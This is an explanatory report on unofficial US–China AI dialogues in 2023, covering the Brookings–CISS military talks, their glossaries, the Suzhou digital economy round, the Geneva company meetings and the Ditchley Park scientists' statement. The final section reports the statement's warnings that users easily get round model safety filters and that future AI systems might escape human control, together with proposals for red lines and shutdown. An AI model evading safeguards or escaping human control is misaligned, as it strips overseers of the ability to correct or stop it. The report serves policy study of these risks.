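# US–China track-two AI dialogues in 2023, from ChatGPT to the Woodside summit

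## What track-two diplomacy is, and why AI became a subject for it

In 2023, American and Chinese experts on artificial intelligence (AI) met unofficially more often than in earlier years, while most channels between their governments were closed or had barely reopened. Existing series of meetings on military AI continued, and new dialogues began, including closed-door talks in Geneva between AI company staff and Chinese experts, and a gathering of leading scientists at Ditchley Park in England. On 15 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold official talks on AI.

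Track one diplomacy means official talks between governments. Track 1.5 brings together people from outside government and some serving officials, who take part in a private capacity. Track two participants are scientists, other experts and former officials, none of whom speaks for a government. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace, gives similar definitions and adds that neither unofficial track carries the weight of a meeting between governments. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, defined track two as a dialogue among non-officials that fills the gap in the official one, according to *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, which convenes such meetings.

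The line between track 1.5 and track two is blurred in dialogues with China. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving and has helped pay for several US–China dialogues, finds the distinction of little use. Its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* explains that Chinese participants can attend only with the Communist Party's permission, and that both sides tend to assume everyone will brief officials at home afterwards. On 31 October 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of AI safety talks. In it, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) likewise expected Chinese participants to be closer to their government, on average, than Americans are. That may limit what they can say, and it affects how others interpret them. Soviet scientists were in a similar position at the Pugwash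 conferences, where researchers from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms from 1957 on.

### How an unofficial talk reaches a government

To influence policy, organisers need to invite people officials will listen to. Former officials are useful because they know the people who now hold their old jobs. Founders Pledge recommends against funding track-two talks that have no connection to policymaking. It suggests that a scientific conference may work better if the aim is only to solve a technical problem.

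At a track-two meeting, participants can try out ideas that would commit a government if a diplomat voiced them. Sometimes an official asks a participant to raise an idea and watch how the other side reacts. Diplomats can then raise it formally if the other side is receptive, and officials can drop it without embarrassing anyone if not. Officials also have participants ask questions for them. The Wire China (2024) reported that early in November 2023, half a dozen of America's most senior retired officers met retired Chinese officers in Beijing. Pentagon and White House officials had asked the Americans to sound out the Chinese side a week before Biden was to meet Xi.

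After a meeting, participants go home and tell others what was discussed. A former US official who attended a track-two meeting on AI in Thailand told DefenseScoop (2024) that former officials can go to old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer". Intelligence services also pass on some of what is said. A participant in the same series, quoted by Founders Pledge, assumed that the Chinese side always brought someone to collect information, and did not mind, because a report through that channel would arrive faster. A government can then adopt an idea, change it, or say that it had nothing to do with the meeting.

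Founders Pledge expects much of the benefit of track-two dialogues to come from the information they provide. States that cannot read a rival's intentions tend to prepare for the worst, and the rival then takes the preparations for a threat. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Ken Alibek, who defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme, recalled that Soviet officials took defensive research at Fort Detrick as a sign of a hidden American weapons programme, even though President Nixon had renounced such weapons. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Rivals could make the same mistake about AI, because satellite photographs can reveal a missile silo but not what software can do. A meeting can help even if the participants are not candid, because observers can learn from who attends, who defers to whom, and whether the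 others respect or ignore an eminent safety researcher.

Unofficial experts can also do work that diplomats lack the time or training to do. Founders Pledge calls this a "diplomatic subsidy", and its best example comes from Pugwash. Negotiators on a nuclear test ban needed a way to tell earthquakes from secret tests, but the Soviets disliked the American proposal for on-site inspectors. Pugwash participants suggested unmanned "black box" seismic detectors. Two senior American officials at the time credited the participants with a breakthrough, although the governments did not end up using the boxes.

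The same contacts can be used to pass warnings in a crisis. A former US policymaker told Founders Pledge that in 2020 Chinese officials feared an American attack in the South China Sea and signalled this through track-two and track 1.5 meetings. The message went up through the Pentagon to its leaders, who phoned their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming. Contacts outside government can also survive a change of administration, and people who have attended such meetings for years may later take government jobs.

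Founders Pledge has the most confidence in a different effect: a single meeting can draw several governments' attention to a neglected danger at once. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that one-party rule could help new ideas take hold in the Soviet Union, because once the general secretary accepted an idea, his support let its advocates prevail against strong institutional opposition. Founders Pledge acknowledges major uncertainty about whether this holds for China.

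The evidence for this is thin. Founders Pledge funds dialogues, so it has a stake in their success, but it acknowledges that it has only partly validated its theories and that self-promotion clouds many of the success stories. It cites one attempt at measurement, by Tobias Böhmelt, who found that official mediation of conflicts was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial efforts ran alongside it. It warns against relying on this figure, because rivals who tolerate unofficial talks may already be the ones most ready to settle.

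### Advice and warnings for organisers of AI talks

Guest and colleagues tried to turn this general advice into instructions for dialogues on AI. They had in mind meetings about catastrophic risks from "misaligned" systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend. The participants would be mostly technical people, with no official representatives. They wanted participants who were well connected to the groups the talks were meant to influence and willing to look beyond official positions. They also wanted organisers to make clear how little influence a participant may have, because otherwise trust suffers when a company does the opposite of what its employee said in the talks.

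The paper favoured neutral venues and named Singapore and Switzerland as countries on fairly good terms with both powers. It also leaned towards inviting people from third countries, whose presence makes it harder to see the event as a contest between two sides. But of the ten countries that produce the most AI research, India is the only one besides the United States and China that is not a clear American ally, so adding other countries can easily tilt the dialogue against the Chinese. The paper set no fixed rule on repeat attendance, since inviting the same people back builds stronger relationships but fewer of them.

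The guide covers three ways in which a dialogue could do harm:

- Talk of how powerful AI may become can whet the appetite for building it. The authors had seen this happen repeatedly among people they briefed on the risks. They advised facilitators to keep to safety and to avoid dwelling on military uses, which encourage each side to think about winning.
- Participants can lose standing at home. Critics may accuse them of consorting with an adversary, and officials may suspect them of running a private foreign policy. Some Pugwash scientists suffered this way.
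- Technical know-how can leak. Safety methods and methods for making AI more capable overlap, so a detailed discussion of one can give away the other. The authors thought the added danger small, since a researcher who wants to share an insight can publish it.

Guest and Williams (2024) later added, in *Topics for track IIs*, that participants might reveal how far their own country had progressed, a concern closer to those of national security officials.

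The paper's advice on military uses would rule out the main subject of some older US–China dialogues. It suits the kind of meeting the authors had in mind, which they said other kinds could complement. Their method also calls for some caution, because they drew on Pugwash, a 1975 conference about the hazards of recombinant DNA, a series of workshops on AI ethics and handbooks written mainly for mediators of violent conflicts, and they acknowledged that they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues.

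### What the sceptics doubt

Officials often ask what people outside government can deliver. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said he had heard this question both as an official and since, and he put it to his colleague R. David Edelman, also a former official, in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman acknowledged that outsiders are not the government and that track two can never claim better access than track one. But he said it can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. He added that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies of every question and rely on others to supply them. Hass had found progress uneven over seven years of meetings, with several that seemed to achieve nothing before one moved things forward.

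Both men belong to the dialogue they were defending. Their answer adequately addresses the criticism that people outside government cannot bind anyone, since nobody asks them to. It leaves open how often governments adopt ideas from these meetings. Because the meetings are deniable, a government can use those ideas without saying so, and anyone who did not take part has to rely on participants' accounts.

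Guest and Williams note that US policymakers sometimes also object to making concessions merely to get China to join talks. Better ideas from the participants would not address this objection.

### Official relations from August 2022 to mid-2023

Track two could fill wide gaps in official dialogue during this period. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded on 5 August with *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled talks between theatre commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on military safety at sea. It suspended climate talks and cooperation on narcotics, transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants. AI was not on the list, and the two presidents did not endorse a dialogue on it until the Woodside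 summit.

Two months later AI itself became a grievance. On 7 October the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, build supercomputers and make advanced semiconductors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), justified the rules by citing China's use of such hardware for weapons of mass destruction, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses. One official quoted there also pointed to China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese experts therefore came to discuss AI safety in 2023 while the American government was trying to cut their country's supply of AI hardware.

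Biden and Xi tried to repair relations in November 2022, when they met in Indonesia and agreed that Secretary of State Antony Blinken would visit Beijing. It would have been the first such trip since October 2018. On 3 February 2023, hours before he was due to leave, Blinken postponed the trip because a Chinese balloon was drifting over the United States, as DW's *Blinken postpones China trip over suspected spy balloon* (2023) recounts. American officials called the balloon a surveillance craft, and the Chinese foreign ministry called it a weather balloon that had blown off course. An American fighter shot it down the next day. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin then asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, but China declined, according to Ruwitch (2023), in *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call*. A Chinese defence spokesman said that the shooting had "failed to create a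 proper atmosphere for dialogue" (The Washington Times, 2023).

Civilian contacts recovered first, with Blinken visiting Beijing in June and the climate envoy John Kerry following in July. Military contacts did not recover. The US Department of Defense wrote in the fact sheet for its *2023 China Military Power Report* (2023) that the Chinese military had largely denied, cancelled or ignored its requests throughout 2022 and into 2023. Defence Minister Li Shangfu, whom the United States had sanctioned in 2018, refused to hold talks with Austin in Singapore. Yet in July he received Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who was then 100 and a private citizen. The State Department stressed that Kissinger had gone "under his own volition", according to Radio Free Asia's *Kissinger meets China's top diplomat as Kerry wraps up climate talks*.

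### What ChatGPT changed

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of this freeze. Unofficial US–China talks already regularly covered military AI, notably in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. ChatGPT drew attention to general-purpose systems, which can write prose and computer code and answer questions on almost any subject. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier AI. People worried less about what one army might do with them than about dangers to everyone, such as a terrorist using AI to help build a weapon or a system that its own developers cannot control.

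Guest and colleagues traced the new concern to ChatGPT and GPT-4, to reports of strange behaviour by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and to two public statements on AI risk that Chinese and Western experts had signed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates the concern in China to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. But Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, said in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that discussion of frontier risks "really took off" after ChatGPT.

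Ng also recalled that influential people had described AI as a zero-sum race and argued that China would do little about its risks. An unofficial meeting could test that belief. Guest and colleagues feared that developers in each country would skip precautions because they expected the other side to do so, and hoped that a public statement by experts from both countries would weaken that expectation. The scientists who met at Ditchley Park signed such a statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

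Guest and colleagues suggested that participants in AI dialogues discuss government licences for training the most powerful models, safety tests before release, and registers of who owns large clusters of AI chips. The registers were bound to be a delicate subject a year after the export controls. Military AI stayed on the agenda, and a commentary in China-US Focus predicted that the most productive talks on it would still happen in track two, where experts could work through case studies and simulations. But retired generals and diplomats could not explain how a frontier model behaves or what tests it had passed. Staff at private companies and university laboratories had much of that knowledge, so organisers who wanted to discuss it had to include them.

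## Dialogues begun before ChatGPT: military AI and the digital economy

When ChatGPT appeared, American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI for several years. The best documented talks are between Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University. After CISS ran a session on AI governance at an international forum in July 2019, Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, about a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave this account in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a webinar with members of both teams.

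Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue while at Brookings, recalled in the webinar that people in both capitals were then talking about an AI arms race. AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, had persuaded many that AI was advancing very fast. The two governments barely discussed AI with each other, which Meserole feared would feed a security dilemma. He also hoped that norms worked out between the two leading powers would spread to other countries, as he thought nuclear non-proliferation norms had.

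Fu chaired the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, chaired the American side. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, funded the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams met in Beijing on 23 October 2019 and in Munich the following February. They held the next four rounds online, the last on 7 April 2022 (CISS, 2022).

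The eighth round, in Milan on 29 September, is the only one that certainly took place in 2023. The ninth followed in Munich on 18 February 2024. The seventh took place some time after April 2022 and before 10 August 2023, when CISS counted seven rounds. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, wrote that the teams kept to two dialogues a year even when relations were at their worst. But they held only three in 2022 and 2023 combined, although a working group also met twice by video in the late summer of 2023. Brookings described the meeting places as neutral countries, but Germany and Italy are both NATO allies of the United States.

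The Chinese team included scholars of international relations, a specialist in military law and an expert on human-computer interaction. It also included two retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University, part of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The list of members in CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". The list omits Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, another PLA institution, although he had been the Chinese project lead and had helped close the Milan round.

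Ryan Hass of Brookings led the American project team. Colin Kahl, who had recently left the Pentagon's top policy job, spoke in Milan and became head of the delegation. Another member, Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, designs war games. Michael Sellitto of the American AI company Anthropic moderated one of the Milan sessions, according to CISS (2023), so staff from frontier AI companies had begun to appear even in the older military talks.

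Both institutions called the dialogue track two, but they invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, as Xiao and Zhu described.

### Memos, war games and broad understandings

Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos explaining how it understood a topic. Meserole thought the most useful memos were about how AI fails. If one side thinks its rival is unaware of these failures, it has a reason to skimp on safety too, but the memos showed that the other side's experts knew about the problems. Meserole believed this had helped counter the argument for rushing, though he cited no weapons programme that had slowed down as a result.

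The teams also worked through hypothetical crises. CISS reported that in October 2021 they discussed five in which autonomy or AI led to escalation. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, because she wanted participants to think about a shared danger. Even the early scenarios included nuclear use, though the organisers had not been sure participants would be ready to discuss it. When the teams could meet in person again, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. The teams also took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider found that each side chose subjects that showed what it feared most. In Milan the scenarios included swarms of different types of drone and the use of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The experts discussed how to keep commanders from relying too heavily on algorithms.

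By April 2024, Brookings could report three understandings between the teams:

- The use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, especially the principles of distinction (attackers must tell civilians from combatants) and proportionality (the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain).
- Such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control.
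- Humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.

The last of these is the most precise of the three, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed it in November 2024. The other two leave most of the difficulty unresolved, as the experts recognised in 2022, when they agreed that force must comply with the law but saw that the two sides might interpret compliance differently. Practical measures came more slowly. Replying to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Kahl later listed steps that the governments could still explore, including a common way of classifying AI failures, advance notice of exercises with autonomous systems, and an exchange of testing principles.

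Participants in such talks passed some of what they learned directly to US officials. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, held a workshop in Washington on preventing accidents with uncrewed and autonomous weapons. Officials from the Defense and State Departments attended. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, people who had recently taken part in a US–China track-two dialogue told attendees what they believed was feasible with the Chinese. Founders Pledge, which helped pay for the workshop, did not name the dialogue. Schneider ran the scenario exercise, about a crisis in the South China Sea in 2030.

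### Why the teams wrote two glossaries

The experts realised early that they were using the same words for different things. At the seventh round they set up a working group on terminology, which first met on 10 August 2023. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and CISS reported that the two sides had jointly interpreted 25. Its interim report dates these figures to February 2023, before the group had met, which is probably an error for February 2024.

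"Joint interpretation" also suggests more agreement than there was. After the group's second meeting, on 19 September, CISS (2023) referred to 25 "overlapping entries" and said that the experts would keep discussing how to interpret them. The 25 were most likely terms that both sides had agreed to explain. In Munich the teams discussed the first six: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. They compared the definitions their governments' agencies had published and did not try to write a shared one, which Brookings feared would be a lowest common denominator.

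The entries on autonomous weapons show what a compromise would have hidden. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) uses the Pentagon's definition: a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) follows a Chinese government paper submitted to the United Nations in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features:

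- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention throughout its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns and extends its own functions in ways that humans cannot predict.

A drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch is therefore autonomous in the American sense but falls outside China's category of unacceptable weapons. China could support a ban on that category and still build most of what the Pentagon calls autonomous weapons. The two governments might have thought they agreed on what to prohibit if they had used a single vague definition.

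The experts also differed over "meaningful human control", a phrase common in debates about such weapons. The Chinese experts noted that it was not an official military term and took it to mean that a human confirms critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike. The American entry, borrowed from two scholars, requires that the operator know enough to judge that the attack is lawful, that the weapon be properly designed and tested, and that its users be trained. A hurried officer who approves every target on a screen might meet the Chinese definition but not the American one.

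There were also practical reasons for separate lists. Nobody on either team had the authority to define terms for a government, and the American team stated that none of its definitions was official. The published material was also uneven. Schneider said in the webinar that the United States had issued policies on the military use of AI, while the dialogue was still waiting for similar documents from China. The Chinese team drew on a PLA dictionary from 2011, a military encyclopaedia and the UN paper, and compiled its definition of "intelligent weapons" from two decades of Chinese scholarship.

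Xiao was encouraged by the example of the five recognised nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks. The AI glossaries came out in August 2024, only about a year after the working group first met, but the task was easier because neither side had to accept the other's wording. Xiao and Zhu acknowledged that the teams still disagreed on how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence, which matters for any rule based on how autonomous a weapon is. The teams kept adding terms. At the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, they discussed what "loss of control" means, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

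### A second military series: "from principles to practice"

Another group of former officials and experts had begun discussing AI in about 2018, but much less is public about it. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, published in May 2024, quotes two American participants but names no organiser. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, who joined the group in about 2020. The other, a former senior official, spoke anonymously.

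The former official said that the Chinese participants had wanted to begin with general principles, while the Americans wanted to move "from principles to practice". The Americans used a tabletop exercise to make their case. In one version, a weapon belonging to one of two imaginary countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, hits an aircraft and kills the other country's pilot. The country that owns the weapon insists that the algorithm went wrong and nobody intended the strike. The players quickly saw that in a tense relationship nobody would believe this unless the government had done extensive work on safety standards and openness before the accident. According to the former official, the exercise was an eye-opener for the Chinese, who accepted that they would have to discuss details.

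Definitions took time here as well. Shanahan said the two sides had talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both put their understanding in writing. Even "system" was a problem, because the Chinese participants might use a word that translates as "platform".

When one session turned to acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested a safety level of 75 per cent. The Americans asked whether he would really accept a one-in-four risk of an accident, and he asked what that would cost: "One dead American?" The former official thought the participant might have been joking but called the exchange contentious.

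The group then drafted standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine its weapons, so the group looked for a procedure that would assure each side that the cause of an accident had been found and that the other would keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. The Americans planned to finalise the proposals in Thailand in May 2024. They had met Pentagon officials beforehand and expected to report back afterwards. The group was next to discuss the use of generative AI to design chemical and biological weapons, a danger that terrorists pose as much as armies do.

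Shanahan also remembered work on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons around 2020. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, also drafted a code, but neither its account nor DefenseScoop's connects the two. According to its *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, the centre brought together Chinese, American and other experts for two years. They included academics and former officials with backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law. Some had attended UN talks on autonomous weapons, where governments tend to repeat their public positions. The centre wanted to find out in private whether the experts could agree on limits before AI weapons became too common to restrict.

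According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, the experts agreed that *considering* restrictions like those in the draft could make the systems safer, which is much weaker than agreeing to adopt them. CISS (2023) reported that the centre's staff met CISS on 24 October 2023 and argued for a dialogue on the risks of military AI.

### The PLA's reluctance, and worries about spying

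Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, argued in 2022 that the main obstacle to diplomacy on AI was China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, he disclosed that the Pentagon had twice asked to discuss AI risks during his time at the center. Both times the PLA refused to put the topic on the agenda. He argued that talks with Chinese diplomats could not replace talks with the PLA, because the PLA answers to the Communist Party and the foreign ministry has little authority to speak for it. He also thought that China had no reason to change course, since it won praise for calling for dialogue without having to take part. He cited Fu Ying among those making such calls.

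A scholar from a PLA university led the Chinese team in the track-two project, and two people from that university helped write the Chinese glossary. Chinese participants need permission to attend such meetings, so the military was probably willing to let its experts discuss AI weapons with Americans, at least unofficially. Allen also complained that China backed a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons while its companies exported weapons advertised as capable of lethal autonomy. China's narrow definition of these weapons may partly explain this, but it also makes the proposed ban less valuable.

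Allen's central claim still holds, because scholars and retired colonels cannot commit the PLA to anything or disclose how it tests its systems, and the Americans in the dialogue were still waiting for published Chinese policy in 2025. Xiao and Zhu, writing from the Chinese side just before the first official talks, thought governments would find general AI governance easier to discuss than military AI and were unlikely to communicate about the latter. They used this to argue for continuing the unofficial military dialogue. Their argument is reasonable, but in making it they also conceded that years of track-two work had not removed the obstacle Allen described.

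Another objection is that such meetings help Chinese intelligence. The former official in the second military series, who did not mind being reported on, said, "We actually want to impart information." Shanahan said that he understood the critics and went into every meeting aware of the risk. Neither answer addresses what participants might reveal by accident. The glossary work carried less risk because the experts relied largely on published documents. Scenario games reveal more because each side learns what the other worries about, though that was one of the reasons for playing them. Kahl saw a larger version of this problem in agreements on military AI, where the openness needed to check compliance could expose real weaknesses and deter governments from making an agreement.

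### The digital economy dialogue

AI also became a topic in a dialogue about trade and technology. The National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit organisation in New York, and the China-U.S. Green Fund, a Chinese investment fund, held the dialogue's sixth round in Suzhou on 9–10 December 2023. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led seven Americans. Xu Lin, the fund's chairman, led thirteen Chinese delegates, several of them from the semiconductor industry. The meeting took place three weeks after the Woodside summit, too late to influence the decision to open official talks, but participants could still try to shape those talks.

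The Brookings and CISS teams had worked quietly for years, but the Suzhou delegates addressed their recommendations to both governments in a public document, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2023). They wanted official AI talks to begin before the next international AI safety summit, due in May 2024. Alongside those talks, they proposed a track 1.5 process in which ministries, academics and companies would work on security protocols and exchange regulatory experience. China could explain its rules on generative AI and watermarking, and the United States could describe how companies develop the most advanced models. Like the Brookings and CISS teams, the delegates had run into problems with language, and they called for a regularly updated glossary in English and Chinese that would include terms such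 as "frontier AI".

Their most ambitious idea was a set of "green lanes", approved areas in which American and Chinese companies could develop AI together. Healthcare, climate change and non-sensitive business uses would come first. The governments would agree on what data could cross the border and review models for unacceptable risks. They would also work with companies on a code of conduct for generative AI. The delegates advised that, for the time being, both governments should neither require nor forbid developers to release their models for anyone to use and modify.

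The same list included advice against national-security restrictions on exports of AI chips, two months after Washington had tightened its own controls. The advice appears under the green lanes, so the American delegates may have meant it to apply only there. Elsewhere the document attributes demands to one side or the other. The Chinese delegates thought the most fruitful cooperation on AI would require agreement on data flows and on the scope of chip controls. The Americans wanted China to stop preventing foreign businesspeople from leaving the country.

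At the next round, however, both sides agreed that the American and Chinese technology sectors had grown further apart since Suzhou, and attributed this to both governments' security and economic concerns, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). The delegates had been realistic in starting with healthcare and climate, where cooperation threatens neither side much, but even there they needed governments to agree on data. They had also proposed a code of conduct for companies developing generative AI, although neither delegation included anyone from a leading developer.

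## The new meetings of 2023: company staff in Geneva and scientists at Ditchley Park

Before the Suzhou round, staff from the leading AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Canada's Cohere met Chinese experts at two closed meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2023. In October a separate group, mostly university scientists, met at Ditchley Park near Oxford and published a joint statement. Both groups focused more on the dangers of frontier AI than on weapons.

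### Two closed meetings in Geneva

Nearly everything publicly known about the Geneva meetings comes from one Financial Times report of 11 January 2024, which relied heavily on anonymous participants. Other outlets repeated the story with almost no reporting of their own, so their agreement on a detail does not confirm it.

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on the Middle East and North Africa, brought the participants together. The three companies sent scientists and policy experts. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, all major Chinese AI companies, did not take part, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024). Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend. The three participating companies and Tsinghua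 declined to comment.

Salman Shaikh, the group's founder, said on the record that the main aim was to draw attention to the "vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities" of AI models in use around the world (Cohen, 2024, *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*). The participants discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion and investment in safety research. They also explored technical cooperation and drafted policy ideas. One negotiator expected later meetings to take up technical proposals for keeping AI systems in line with each society's laws and norms. That would let the two sides work on making AI systems follow rules without first agreeing on the rules.

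Another attendee argued that nobody could set international standards on AI safety without agreement among "this set of actors", and that others would follow if they agreed. The guest list weakens this argument, because it included neither Google nor any Chinese company that would have to apply the standards. Officials who regulate ByteDance may listen to a Tsinghua professor, which could be why the organisers chose such people, but he cannot change how ByteDance trains its models. The company employees could at least describe their own firms' practices. OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July, so their staff could explain those commitments at the October meeting.

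The retellings disagree about the role of governments. Firstpost wrote that the meetings had support from the White House and from British and Chinese officials. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, the organisers had only briefed the three governments beforehand. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* also reported that all three knew in advance, and Cohen wrote only that the White House was aware of the planning. These versions seem to come from a single unnamed negotiator. Most likely the governments were only briefed, since three of the four accounts say only that governments knew about the meetings. Firstpost may have been influenced by a comment from the Chinese embassy in London, which told the Financial Times that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance.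 The quoted comment stated a general policy and did not mention Geneva.

Accounts of the talks' influence also conflict. Cohen and Firstpost reported that the talks fed into discussions around the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July and the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. The Asia Business Daily instead reported that the Geneva participants discussed proposals that had come up at those two events. That cannot be true of the Bletchley summit, which took place after the second Geneva meeting. Neither Cohen nor Firstpost identifies a proposal from Geneva that reached either event, so their claim is hard to test. DailyAI, which also retold the story, concluded that little was known about what the talks had achieved.

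Geneva was the kind of neutral venue that Guest and colleagues recommended in their guide for organisers. They also advised seeking non-partisan funding, but the press accounts do not say who paid for the meetings.

### The scientists at Ditchley Park

Far more is public about the Ditchley meeting, which ran from 18 to 20 October 2023 and was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

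Two of the four conveners, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The other two were Stuart Russell, who heads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, who was dean of Tsinghua AIR and a former president of Baidu, one of the companies absent from the Geneva meeting.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the event with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, which hosts private discussions at the house. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the event was meant to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the guide with Guest and colleagues, was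 the press contact and signed the statement. The guide and the statement both came out on 31 October, just before the Bletchley summit.

CHAI listed nineteen signatories. Tsinghua AIR noted that only some of the participants had signed, so at least two people probably did not, and neither organisation explained why. Four signatories held posts in China: Yao, Zhang, HongJiang Zhang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of AI, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Most of the rest were professors at American, Canadian and British universities, and no signatory listed a current post at a frontier AI company.

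### What the signatories proposed

In the statement, the signatories first warned that users could easily get round the safety filters on existing models, and that such models might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They then warned that future systems might escape human control, and that even systems that did what their designers intended could destabilise or disempower existing institutions. Taking these dangers together, they believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

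The signatories first asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level. The requirement would cover creating, selling or using such a model, including open-source copies and models derived from them. It was meant to let governments see emerging risks that they were missing. The signatories did not say where to set the threshold or how to measure it. Open-source models would be the hardest to register, because anyone can download and alter one, and the authorities may never learn that the new version exists. The Suzhou delegates were more cautious about open release seven weeks later.

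The signatories also recommended that governments monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. This would be domestic regulation, with Beijing monitoring its own data centres, so Washington would not learn about China's stock of chips. That probably made it easier for the Chinese scientists to sign.

The next proposal was for independent auditors to examine the safety of developers' frontier models and the developers' information security, including protection of the models from theft. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments, their policies for managing risk, and predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. If a model did not behave as predicted in a test, this would show that its developer did not understand it well, even if the behaviour did no harm.

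The signatories also wanted governments to define red lines, things an AI system must never do or be able to do. Operators would have to shut down any system that crossed one immediately, along with every copy, and governments would cooperate to create and preserve the ability to do this. The statement names no specific red line, so Chinese and American scientists could sign it without agreeing on which behaviour was intolerable. Shutting down every copy would be very difficult once a developer had published a model for anyone to download, which may be one reason the signatories wanted open-source copies registered.

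Before releasing a system, developers would have to satisfy regulators that it would not cross the red lines. For the most advanced models, they would also have to do so during training. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a regulator has to find a fault before it can stop a product. Russell was blunter in CHAI's press release, saying that developers who could not show that their approach was safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Bengio wanted developers to show this before training started. The two Chinese conveners were milder in the same release. Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research, and Yao for working together as a global community.

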